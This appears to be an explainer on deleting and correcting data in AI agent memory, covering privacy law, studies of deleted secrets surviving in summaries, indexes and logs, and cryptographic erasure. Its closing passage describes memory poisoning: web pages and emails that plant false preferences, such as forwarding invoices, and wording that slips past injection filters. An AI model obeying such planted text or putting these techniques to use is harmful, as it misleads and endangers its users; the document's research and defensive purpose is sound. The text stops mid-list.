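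OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Suppose Alice had given ChatGPT her door code that spring and deleted the conversation in June. She would no longer have seen it, but OpenAI would have had to keep ChatGPT's output, including any answer that repeated the code. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or developers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

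The GDPR's exception for legal obligations would not have covered this, because it applies only to obligations under EU or member state law. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, so OpenAI could argue that it needed the logs for the lawsuit. Alice could reply that a conversation about her front door had nothing to do with copyright. The more indiscriminately a company preserves data, the harder it is to argue that it needs each conversation.

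OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. This resembles restriction under Article 18, which allows a company to keep data for legal claims while preventing ordinary use. Restriction stops the code from reappearing in an answer to Alice, but it does not erase the code.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in June 2025. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, the general duty to preserve newly deleted chats. The logs OpenAI had already preserved remained available for the lawsuit.

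An agent's memory needs a way to suspend erasure when a court requires it. The software should limit the suspension to the entries the order covers, keep those entries out of prompts, and resume deletion when the order ends. Not storing the data protects them better than these limits do. For example, a courier may need Alice's door code for an afternoon. If the agent never writes the code to its log, there is no entry to preserve when an order arrives.

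### Deleting and correcting under Californian law

If Alice lived in California, the California Consumer Privacy Act would give her rights to delete and correct information held by businesses that meet certain size or data thresholds. These rights differ from her GDPR rights in several ways that matter for an agent.

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice can have deleted | any personal data about her, if a listed ground applies | personal information the business collected from her |
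| What she can have corrected | inaccurate or incomplete personal data | inaccurate personal information |
| Keeping data to repair software | no specific exception | allowed if reasonably necessary to fix errors in existing functions |
| Copies in backups | no specific exception | deletion can wait until the business restores the backup or uses it for certain purposes |
| Normal deadline | one month | 45 days |

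Alice gave the agent her door code, so the right to delete would cover E4. It is less clear that this right would cover E2, which the agent produced itself, or E5, which came from a web page. For those she would have to rely mainly on the right to correct, which doesn't depend on where the information came from. Californian law, like the EU court, considers the purpose of the data when someone asks for a correction.

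The exception for repairing software could help a developer who wants to keep E2 to find out why the agent misreads menus. But the business must reasonably need the information for the repair, so the exception would not justify keeping every message forever.

California's regulations also let a business delete disputed information instead of correcting it, if the deletion would not harm the consumer or if she agrees to it. Deleting E2 would satisfy Alice but remove the explanation for the booking on day 10. To preserve that explanation, the business can correct the current view and keep the original entry, but it may keep the entry only where an exception applies.

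Since January 2026, the regulations have also required businesses to take measures so that corrected information stays corrected. An agent that removes "vegetarian" from Alice's profile but later rereads the same menu could restore the mistake. To prevent this, the agent has to keep a record of the correction and check new extractions against it.

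## What remains after a user deletes a memory?

Suppose Alice asks her agent to forget her door code, and the software deletes E4, the database row that holds the message containing the code. The company has a legal duty to erase the code, but copies of "4471" may still be in many other places. The model can read some of these copies and could repeat the code in an answer. Other copies are in files the agent never opens, where only someone with access to the storage could find them.

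| Where the code can survive | How it got there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts, summaries and profiles | the model wrote them from E4 | the model |
| Alice's other messages | she mentioned the code more than once | the model |
| The current session | the model has already read E4 and may have planned with it | the model, until the session ends |
| Logs of prompts and answers | the software recorded each call to the model | people with access to the logs, and the model if it can search them |
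| A history table | the software saved the old text of each changed memory | developers and anyone who has the file |
| Embeddings in index files | the software marked the embedding as deleted but left it in place | anyone who has the file |
| Free database pages | the database released the space without overwriting it | anyone who has the file |
| Backups | someone copied the files before the deletion | anyone who has the backup |

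Alice's agent could also learn the code again by rereading an old email in which she gave it to a courier. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent may reacquire forgotten information through its tools.

### Copies in facts and summaries

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted secrets such as door codes in long conversations and had language models write the memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied 14 of 35 secrets exactly into a fact or summary, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of 71.

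Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, compared five ways of deleting such secrets. They added invented codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 to chat histories, deleted them, and then tried to extract them. Some prompts asked for the code directly, some asked what the agent remembered about the user, and others pretended to be debugging commands. The Forgetting Residue Score for one layer of memory is

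FRS_t = E[AER_t(M′, c)],

where t is the layer (original messages or summaries), M′ is the memory after deletion, c is the code, and AER_t is the rate at which the model reproduces c exactly from that layer. E means the average over all the codes. The researchers report the score of the worst layer. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B with a memory that summarises key facts:

| Deletion mode | What it does | Score |
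|---|---|---|
| No deletion | leaves everything in place | 0.21 |
| Raw only | removes the code from the original messages | 0.21 |
| Raw plus new summaries | also rewrites the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0 |
| Full purge | removes the code from every layer and drops empty entries | 0 |
| Tombstone | replaces the code with "[REDACTED]" in every layer | 0 |

Deleting only the original messages therefore had no measurable effect. The score was as low as 0.21 only because the summaries had often left out the code. In a memory of unsummarised messages, the score was 0.79 before deletion. GPT-4o-mini gave similar results, with a score of 0.22 after raw-only deletion and zero for the last three modes.

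The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and its codes were easy to find because they always appeared in the same form. The test would have missed Alice's code if a summary had spelled it out as "forty-four seventy-one." The researchers also didn't check embeddings or caches for traces of the deleted memories.

### Rebuilding a secret from what is left

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can recover a secret that no longer appears anywhere in full. In each test, one agent received an invented secret, stored a summary, and then lost the original message. To rule out guessing, a matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret.

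In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact secret in reply to a single direct question for 68% of 200 profiles, and for 64% of another 200 profiles with different wording and vocabulary. The matched agents never gave it. Since the "summary" in this test repeated the messages word for word, the model only had to copy the secret from it.

A second test was harder. Each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number, and the memory kept these in three separate entries along with a rule for joining them. The complete secret appeared nowhere, yet the models usually rebuilt it:

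| Model | Profiles with familiar wording | Profiles with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 85.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Similarly, a search for "4471" would miss the entries "Alice lives in flat 44" and "The door code is the flat number followed by 71". When the researchers left out the number, no model rebuilt the full secret, but the models still revealed the other parts.

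Removing or rebuilding every entry derived from the deleted message reduced recovery of the deleted information to zero. That result depends on the benchmark's complete record of the messages each entry came from, and real agents rarely have such a record.

A recovered secret can also return to memory if the software stores the agent's answer, which creates a new entry with a recent date. In the first set of profiles, Qwen recovered 76 secrets. In a fresh session, it gave 64 of them again when its answers had not been stored, and all 76 when they had. Mistral and Phi-3 showed a smaller increase or none. A filter that blocks the deleted text from being stored prevents the new entry but doesn't remove the old copies.

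Scoring software can miss a leak. With the original answer format, it recorded no recoveries for Mistral or Phi-3 because the models had put the secret in a field that it didn't read. The secret appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104.

These were artificial codes that a program could check letter by letter, so the results provide little evidence about facts, such as an illness, that ordinary messages can imply without stating. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 456 invented secrets of that kind. Inferring some of them requires linking several records. For example, a contract mentions a company, a filing shows who owns it, and notes about a dinner reveal whom the owner married. The researchers deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from them, then asked the model a multiple-choice question about the secret. The model answered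 once using the memory's own search and once with all the surviving evidence in its prompt.

In a store that retrieved single messages, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 59.9% of the questions through search and 98.2% with the evidence supplied. Zhang and colleagues call the relative gap the hidden-risk share:

(98.2 − 59.9) / 98.2 = 39%

With a store that retrieved whole sessions, search led to a right answer for only 17% to 29% of the secrets, depending on the model. When the evidence was supplied directly, the figure was still 97% to 99%. The store still contained the secrets but was worse at finding them, so an agent's failure to answer is weak evidence that it has forgotten.

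The researchers then let a model choose ten more messages to delete for each secret. Deleting the right three would have been enough on average, but between 39% and 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, mostly because the search for candidates missed too much of the evidence. A company shouldn't delete all such evidence automatically, because each message also records something else that the user may want to keep. It could instead show the user the messages that still point to the secret and let her choose which to delete.

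### Requests that change nothing

Many users will simply tell the agent to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems with 135 such requests in conversations with 50 invented users. Each conversation had a second version with small talk in place of the request. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it retained the fact in the second version, so never having stored it didn't count as forgetting.

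No system passed the test for more than 1.5% of the requests to forget. To pass, the agent had to withhold the fact even when the researchers tried to trick it, learn a new fact of the same kind, and keep unrelated facts. Scores on the separate measures were also poor. With GPT-5.6 Luna as its model, Mem0 correctly treated the information as forgotten in 8.5% of the direct questions. LangMem reached 37.9% but preserved only 20.0% of the unrelated facts. The simplest system had no way to delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as one more message.

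Even when a deletion reaches the memory, the information may remain in the session in progress. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted memory records while agents were working. The agents still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of cases, exactly as often as without deletion, because it remained in summaries, plans and the KV cache. This cache stores the results of the model's calculations on text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to repeat them.

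After being told to forget something, the agent did not reveal it when asked one ordinary question, but a set of six probing questions always extracted it. Removing the information from the original text was not enough either. In one test, the agent still acted on a preference the user had withdrawn in 80% of episodes, without mentioning it. Searching only the agent's replies for the deleted words would have missed this.

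### Files the agent never opens

Vector databases often keep the embeddings they appear to delete. Many use an index that links each embedding to similar ones, and a search follows these links. Removing an embedding would break some of the links, so the software only marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database. The database's normal interface no longer returned the records, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file. They also recovered deleted embeddings from an index in FAISS, a search library that has no delete function for that type of index. They could not read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but its storage grew after the deletion.

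The researchers used Vec2Text to turn embeddings back into text. The program guesses a text, computes its embedding and adjusts the guess to get closer to the target. It recovered 46.4% of the places and 25.5% of the people's names from 98 deleted biographies. It also recovered about half of the surnames from 1,000 invented medical records, but no birth dates or record numbers. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers retrained it on medical text.

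These results suggest that Vec2Text would have difficulty recovering a door code, but an attacker who knows how such messages are worded could more easily test guesses against the deleted embedding. Ameur and colleagues compared each deleted embedding with those of 100 candidate sentences that differed only in the secret. The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of 35 secrets. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so finding the right one is harder than with 100 candidates, but an attacker could still try them all.

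An attacker may be able to recover deleted messages without the embeddings. All 35 deleted messages were still in the free pages of the SQLite database that Ameur and colleagues used, because SQLite normally marks the space as reusable and overwrites it only when it needs room for new data.

Mem0's delete operation writes another copy of the memory's text to a history table, as Ameur and colleagues found when they read the code of version 2.2.1. They then gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, searched for the resulting memories and deleted every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets remained in the history database after 20 deletions. Mem0's developer reference also describes a history service whose records can include a memory's previous text and the event type DELETE. Such a table helps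 people explain past actions, but it also keeps the deleted text.

Deleted entries can affect searches too. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, found that a deleted record measurably changed which other records ChromaDB retrieved. With five queries, they could detect this effect with 61.1% accuracy. The effect reveals much less than a readable copy would, but it can be detected without access to the files.

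### What commercial agents still revealed

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, such as health conditions, finances and family events. They mentioned the attributes in ordinary conversations or in pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this". They then deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each attribute.

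The table also compares each agent's visible memory with what it revealed when asked about one attribute at a time. For this comparison, the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memories.

| Agent | Answers that revealed an attribute after full deletion | Additional attributes found by direct questions, compared with visible memory |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% | 31.3 percentage points |
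| Replika | 15.4% | 9.6 |
| Copilot | 10.4% | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 3.7% | 30.1 |
| Claude | 2.1% | 0.0 |

The figures in the last column come from the ordinary conversations and average 21.2 points, compared with 25.5 for pasted text. Gemini and Copilot showed no saved memories after the ordinary conversations. Users can't select a memory for deletion if they can't see it, so a gap this large also weakens their control over the memories they can't see.

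The leakage rates are uncertain, partly because they may include lucky guesses. The researchers gave the invented people unusual details to prevent this, but that is difficult for attributes with few possible values, such as relationship status. The rates also don't subtract how often the assistant would have guessed correctly for an account that had never received the information. They varied widely too. Direct questions to Copilot revealed 23.8% of the attributes after ordinary conversations but only 1.9% after pasted text. And 48 hours may be too short for a company to finish deleting data from all its systems. The audit shows that information could still reach users two days after they deleted it, but it doesn't show where the copies were or how long they lasted.

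### When may an agent say that it has forgotten?

Yao and colleagues propose that an agent has forgotten something if it behaves as if it had never observed it. In symbols, a perfect deletion U satisfies

U(R, z) = R^(−z),

where R is the agent's present state, z is the information to forget, and R^(−z) is the state the agent would be in if it had never received z. For models whose output varies, the two agents should give similar answers and take similar actions equally often.

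This is a good standard for what the agent says and does, but it doesn't cover files that never influence it. Mem0 could pass while the code remained in its history table. The standard is also too strict in one respect, because a tombstone may record that Alice deleted a code, which an agent that had never received one wouldn't know. What the agent may tell Alice should depend on what the company has checked:

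| What the agent tells Alice | What the company must have shown |
|---|---|
| "I will no longer use your door code." | The agent neither reveals nor acts on the code, in current or new sessions, even under probing questions and with every related entry in its prompt. |
| "I have erased your door code, except from backups, which expire on 1 March." | In addition, nobody can recover the code from the live databases, indexes, history tables, caches or logs, and the agent will not restore it from a backup. |
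| "I have erased your door code." | In addition, nobody can recover it from any backup. |

To test the first statement, the company can plant artificial codes in test accounts, confirm that the agent can recall them, delete them, and then compare the agent with one that never received them. It should also check that the agent still remembers unrelated facts. For the other two statements, it has to inspect the storage or prove that the remaining data are unreadable. If the agent has already sent the code to a courier, none of these statements covers the courier's copy, so the agent should tell Alice who received it.

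## How can data be erased from a log that must stay intact?

Alice's message "My door code is 4471" is entry E4 in her agent's log. If the log's hash chain covers this text and someone deletes the text, nobody can recompute E4's hash, so an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from tampering. Developers therefore have to decide what the chain will cover before the agent writes its first entry.

### Keeping the text outside the log

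The simplest arrangement stores Alice's message in an ordinary database and puts only a pointer to it in the log. E4 then consists of a time, a source and a random identifier such as "item 8f2c", and the chain covers only these. To erase the code, the software deletes item 8f2c from the database. The chain still verifies, although the pointer now refers to a missing item. The EDPB notes that a blockchain record emptied in this way loses its meaning, but people can still use it to verify the records around it. The identifier has to be random because a name like "alice-door-code" would still reveal something about her after the deletion.

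A pointer doesn't protect the text from being altered before it is erased. Anyone who can write to the database could change "I live in Lyon" to "I live in Lille" in E1, and checking the chain would not reveal the change.

### Keeping a digest of the text

To reveal such changes, the log can also contain a digest, which is a hash of the text stored elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls and records each decision to allow or block a call in a hash chain. The chain also covers digests of the messages and tool arguments, which the gateway keeps in encrypted columns. Once a row is older than the retention period, the software clears its encrypted columns, marks it as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain, but never deletes the row. An auditor can still confirm, for example, that the gateway blocked a call in March, but can no longer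 read what the call contained.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the software removes the encrypted text and keeps the key. One master key encrypts all the sensitive columns, so anyone with that key and an old backup could still read the removed content.

Digests of short texts are also easy to crack. An attacker can't reverse a good hash function, but can hash guesses until one matches the digest in the log. A four-digit door code has only 10,000 possible values, so an ordinary laptop can hash every message from "My door code is 0000" to "My door code is 9999" in well under a second. If the attacker doesn't know how Alice worded her message, trying 1,000 wordings for each code takes ten million hashes, which the laptop can compute in seconds.

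A simple hash chain has the same weakness. E4's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, but the attacker can read that earlier hash in the log. Deleting E4's text would therefore leave enough information to recover the code. The aiAuthZ gateway hashes messages with plain SHA-256 when it checks users' signatures. If its audit chain contains the same digests, short messages remain vulnerable to this attack after redaction.

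The solution is to mix something secret into the digest and destroy it along with the text:

| What the log stores | What an attacker needs to test a guess | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash, H(m) | nothing secret | the attacker can try all 10,000 codes |
| Salted hash, H(r ‖ m) | the random salt r | nobody can test a guess without r |
| Keyed hash, HMAC(k, m) | the secret key k | nobody can test a guess without k |
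| Commitment, C = g^m h^r | the random number r | C fits every possible code equally well |

Here m is the message. A salt is a long random string that the software stores with the message, outside the log. An auditor who has the message and the salt can recompute the digest. Once the software has deleted both, an attacker would have to guess the salt as well as the code, and a 256-bit salt has 2^256 possible values.

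A keyed hash works similarly, but developers often use one key for many entries. If the company deletes Alice's message and keeps the key to verify other entries, anyone with the key can still try all 10,000 codes. Each entry that the company may have to erase separately therefore needs its own key or salt.

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The formula in the table is the Pedersen commitment, in which g and h are public values from a suitable mathematical group. For every possible door code, some r would produce the same C, so once m and r are gone, no amount of computing power can show which code Alice sent. A salted hash can't guarantee this, since its secrecy depends on the search taking too long and the hash function being sound. But a commitment ties the company to its original text only while a certain mathematical problem remains hard, because anyone who solved it could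 find a different text that fits C.

### Tombstones and deletion receipts

Protecting the digest does nothing about the copies of the code in search indexes and caches. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, describe a memory system for the user's own hardware that produces evidence of its deletions. To erase a fact, the system:

1. records a tombstone with the fact's identifier;
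2. deletes the fact from the keyword index, the table of valid times and the store of embeddings;
3. queries all three again to confirm that the fact is gone;
4. issues a receipt, sealed with a keyed hash, that states whether every check succeeded.

When a user erases a whole profile, the system first writes the request to a hash-chained audit file. If that write fails, it deletes nothing, so data can't disappear without a record of the request. Once the request is recorded, the system deletes the profile's data from every database table that contains it. It finds these tables from the database's own structure, so the deletion also covers tables that developers add later.

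The receipt does not cover backups or copies on other machines. The checks query live tables, so they could miss deleted text that remains in free database pages. The key that seals the receipt comes from the same installation, so whoever controls the machine could forge a receipt. The receipt helps an honest operator notice an incomplete deletion, but Alice would have to trust the operator.

### Destroying the key

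Crypto-shredding can work even on backups. The software encrypts each entry before writing it to disk and stores the key elsewhere, so every backup and leftover database page contains only ciphertext. Destroying the key makes all these copies unreadable at once, including any that the company can't find or overwrite. The company doesn't have to wait for its backups to expire before telling Alice that nobody can read her code.

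This works only if the company can destroy every copy of the key. If the nightly backup includes the keys, restoring last week's backup makes the door code readable again. The keys therefore need their own small store, for example in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys.

If the company used a single key for all of Alice's entries, it could erase her whole account but not E4 alone. A separate key for each entry would let it erase just E4. The company could also use one key for each period. To erase E4, the software would then re-encrypt the other entries from that period under a new key and destroy the old one.

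Neither option erases what the agent derived from E4. For example, a summary that reads "Lives in Lyon, door code 4471" stays readable because it has its own key or gets the new one.

### Linera: keys that follow lineage

Linera, which Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, solves this by making the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of the entries behind it. Suppose the agent writes the summary above on day 6 from E1 and E4. Call it D1. On day 7 it writes a profile, D2, from D1. Linera then works as follows:

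1. It computes the keys of E1 and E4 from a secret master key S and a random tag for each entry.
2. It computes D1's key from the keys of E1 and E4 and a value of D1's own.
3. It computes D2's key from D1's key and a value of D2's own.
4. When Alice asks the agent to forget E4, it changes S so that S can no longer produce E4's key.

In symbols, D1's key is

k(D1) = HKDF(k(E1) ‖ k(E4) ‖ F(S, t)),

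where HKDF is a standard function for making keys from secret values, t is D1's tag and F(S, t) is D1's own value. Without E4's key nobody can compute D1's, and without D1's key nobody can compute D2's. The software doesn't need to find D1 or D2, or even know how many copies exist. E1 stays readable because its key doesn't depend on E4. The separate value for D1 lets the agent forget a bad summary, and whatever it derived from that summary, without losing Alice's messages.

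The master key can lose one value and keep the rest because it is built as a tree. The software starts with one random value, the root, and hashes it in two ways to get two branches. It repeats this on each branch until the tree has 32 levels, which gives every possible tag its own value at the bottom. A tree with two levels would end in four values, labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11. To forget 01, the software keeps the value 00 and the branch that leads to 10 and 11, and deletes the root and the branch that led to 00 and 01. It can then still compute the other three values but not 01. Cryptographers call this a puncturable pseudorandom function.

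Linera also encrypts embeddings in groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. When the agent forgets one member, the software rebuilds the group without it, and old copies of the group become unreadable.

The method depends on tracking which entries went into each derived memory. Linera's strict rule counts everything in the model's prompt as a source, whether or not the model used it. Ameur and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which counts only the three texts whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's.

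The test used the 71 planted secrets, most of which Qwen2.5-7B had copied into its memory. After the messages containing the secrets were deleted, an attacker received every file and the current keys. A secret counted as recovered if the attacker found its exact text, used an embedding to pick it out of 100 candidates, or could read a derived memory that mentioned the secret's topic.

| Deletion method | Secrets recovered (of 71) |
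|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion without encryption | 70 |
| A key for each entry, or for each period | 67 |
| Linera, looser rule | 13 |
| Linera, strict rule | 0 |

Using separate keys removed the traces in the files, but the model's own copies still revealed nearly every secret. With the looser rule, the attacker learned the topics of 13 secrets, because the three closest texts didn't always include the message that a summary was based on.

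The researchers also prove that the strict rule protects forgotten entries and everything derived from them, if the cryptography is sound. But the proof applies only if the attacker never had the master key from before the deletion. An attacker who finds an old copy of that key in a backup can read E4, D1 and D2. Forgetting one message also doesn't help if Alice repeated the code in another. The links between entries are not encrypted, so an attacker can still see that a forgotten entry existed and how many memories depended on it.

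### What else disappears with the message

Because the strict rule counts the whole prompt, forgetting E4 also erases memories that have nothing to do with the door code. Suppose the agent wrote a memory from f source messages, and users later ask it to forget a randomly chosen share p of all messages. The memory survives only if none of its sources is among them. Each source escapes with probability 1 − p, so the memory survives with probability of about

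(1 − p)^f.

At p = 1%, a memory with 4 sources has about a 4% chance of being lost (1 − 0.99^4), and a memory with 150 sources has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.99^150).

Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of writing memories. In one, the model read a whole session along with older memories. In the other, it read only four messages at a time.

| What the model read | Average number of sources | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% | Measured loss at 10% |
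|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session and older memories | 181.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% | 99.6% |
| Four messages | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 32.7% |

The formula would give 84% for a memory with 181.5 sources. The prediction is lower because it is the average of the formula's results for each memory's actual number of sources, and some memories had far fewer sources than others.

Forgetting even a single message erased 58 derived memories on average in a run with a smaller model that also read whole sessions. Mem0 gives its extraction model the last ten messages, so when the researchers connected it to Linera and forgot the messages that contained secrets, only 3 of 130 memories survived.

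One remedy is to have the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. In an experiment with session-level memories, the agent's answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct ones. The score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after 1% of the messages were forgotten, and returned to 27.9 after 19 minutes of rewriting.

The other remedy is to write memories from a few messages at a time, which reduces the loss in the first place. With four-message windows, the score started at 31.8 and fell only to 30.7. Small windows made the model more likely to copy secrets word for word, but with Linera those copies became unreadable too. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might benefit more from reading a whole session.

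Rewriting lost notes can make the agent useful again, but it can't recover the agent's original reasoning. Suppose the agent wrote a note on day 6 explaining why it had chosen a hotel, while the door code was also in its prompt. Forgetting E4 makes the note unreadable. The model can write a new explanation on day 30, but that isn't evidence of what the agent was thinking on day 6. Small prompts are the better remedy if the log is meant to explain past actions. An agent that keeps door codes out of prompts for unrelated tasks can later erase the codes without losing the reasons for those tasks.

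### Does the law count this as erasure?

After crypto-shredding, the company may still have E4's ciphertext. Ameur and colleagues write that with Linera, an operator can show that no key exists anywhere for the forgotten message. This claim is stronger than what they prove, because no one can prove that every old copy of the master key is gone. Even if every copy is gone, unreadable data might not legally count as erased.

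In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB accepts that an organisation can answer an erasure request by making the data anonymous. Its assessment of what remains depends on the method:

| What remains | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext without its key | unintelligible until someone breaks the encryption, unless the key leaked earlier |
| Salted or keyed hash without its salt or key | should no longer be linkable to the original, under similar conditions |
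| Perfectly hiding commitment without the text and random number | useless, because nobody can recover or recognise the original |

The EDPB counts hashes as personal data while the salt or key exists, and generally considers plain hashes too weak for a public blockchain. It advises against storing encrypted or hashed personal data on a chain, but does not mention commitments in that advice. For an agent's log, this is a reason to keep the ciphertext in ordinary storage and put only a commitment in the chain.

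The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain when data stop being personal. The draft was open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data about a person are anonymous if nobody can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. Decryption counts as a means of identification even if another party controls it.

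IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, points out that the draft takes account of EDPS v SRB, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to a consultancy, with codes instead of names. The court held that such data can be personal for an organisation that can match the codes to people and anonymous for one that can't. The agency still had to tell the commenters where their comments would be sent, because that duty depended on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments.

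Suppose the company stores Alice's encrypted log with a cloud host that has no keys. In the EDPB's view, the judgment would not make the log anonymous for the host, because the host stores it on the company's behalf. The EDPB would assess the data from the company's perspective, and the company can still decrypt them. Storing the log with such a host therefore doesn't replace destroying the key. Once nobody has the key, the content of E4 may be anonymous for everyone.

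That conclusion is uncertain. The EDPB includes criminals and foreign intelligence agencies among those who might identify someone, so the company can't consider only what law-abiding people would do. The draft also explicitly gives no guidance on laws that require erasure of the original data. The draft therefore supports the argument that crypto-shredding can satisfy Article 17 but doesn't settle the question.

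The rest of the entry may also be personal data. "Alice sent a message on day 5 and later had it erased" is information about Alice even if nobody can read the message. The company needs a separate reason and time limit for keeping such a tombstone.

### If someone breaks the encryption

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some cryptographic methods now used online. According to the companies, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so readers can't tell from the statement whether the encryption in a particular agent's memory is sound.

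Data erased by destroying their encryption key are hard to protect because the ciphertext must stay unreadable for as long as anyone has a copy. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency notice, issued on 2 December, which warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. Researchers expect attacks to improve, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Someone who copied Alice's encrypted log this year could read the erased data without the key if they could break the encryption in 2030.

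The legal status of the data could then change. Under the draft anonymisation guidelines, a company must consider reasonably foreseeable technology when deciding whether data are anonymous. If identification later becomes realistically possible, the EDPB considers the data personal again and holds the company accountable for processing them. Alice couldn't change an exposed diagnosis the way she can change a door code. The blockchain guidelines therefore tell organisations to weigh the effort of breaking the encryption against the sensitivity of the data, and to plan how they would replace a broken algorithm.

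Replacing the encryption algorithm is easiest for entries the company can still read. Linera can already re-encrypt these entries under a new master key, and developers could adapt that operation to use a new algorithm. Linera can't re-encrypt E4, D1 or D2 because their keys no longer exist. The company could encrypt the old ciphertext again with the new algorithm, but only in copies it controls.

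It is safer to delete the ciphertext from live storage as soon as the key is gone and let the backups expire on schedule. Key destruction then has to protect the backups only until they expire. The chain survives these deletions if it covers a commitment to each text instead of the ciphertext. The software can store each commitment's random number with the text, encrypted under the same key, so that destroying the key makes both unreadable. Re-encrypting other entries doesn't break this chain either, because their texts and commitments stay the same.

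A perfectly hiding commitment would not reveal the door code even if someone solved the mathematical problem behind it. But the company could then no longer use the commitment to prove what a surviving entry originally said, and would have to replace it before anyone could forge a matching text.

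## How do attackers plant false memories, and can the damage be undone?

On day 8, Alice's agent read a web page and stored E5, "Alice wants Acme Travel recommended first." Alice never said this. Whoever wrote the page needed no access to her account or the agent's memory, and doesn't need to do anything more. From then on, the agent may retrieve E5 whenever Alice asks about a trip.

Security researchers call planting false memories in an agent "memory poisoning". It extends an older attack, prompt injection, in which an agent reads an outsider's text and mistakes it for instructions from its user. Ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, because the next session starts without the text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one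 invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

The attacker may be an ordinary business. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender Security Research Team published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on companies that plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that such attacks are practical in real products. Alice would find E5 hard to notice because each recommendation of Acme Travel looks like normal advice.

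Filters for prompt injection look for commands, so they can miss such entries. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, planted false memories through emails and calendar invitations. When they asked a GPT model to check the texts for prompt injection, it detected 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, detected none of either kind.

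### Routes into the memory

*AgentPoison* (2024) showed that an attacker who can write to an agent's memory can plant entries that the agent retrieves when a query contains a chosen trigger. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time when poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the memory. *MINJA* (2025) showed that an attacker without write access can plant entries through ordinary queries, which endangers any memory that several users share.

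Most later studies assume that the attacker controls only something the agent reads, such as a web page, a document, an email, a tool result or a message from another agent. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which such material becomes a lasting memory:

| Channel | What starts the write | How E5 could get in |
|---|---|---|
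| Direct instruction | text that tells the agent to remember something | the agent takes the page's text for a request from Alice |
| Standing policy | the developer's general instruction to save useful information | the agent judges the claim to be a useful preference |
| Compaction | a full context window or the end of a session | a summary mixes the page's claim with Alice's own remarks |
| Experience | the agent finishes a task and saves the steps | the agent books through Acme Travel and saves that as its method |

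They trace these openings to nine weaknesses: two in language models, two in the prompts that govern memory, and five in the surrounding software. For example, a model can't reliably identify which source a statement came from once statements from different sources share a context window. Compaction prompts rarely include instructions to keep sources separate, and the software usually stores the result without checking it.

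Dash and colleagues sort the attacks into six classes:

- commands to store something;
- commands that wait for a routine reply from the user;
- claims repeated until a summary includes them;
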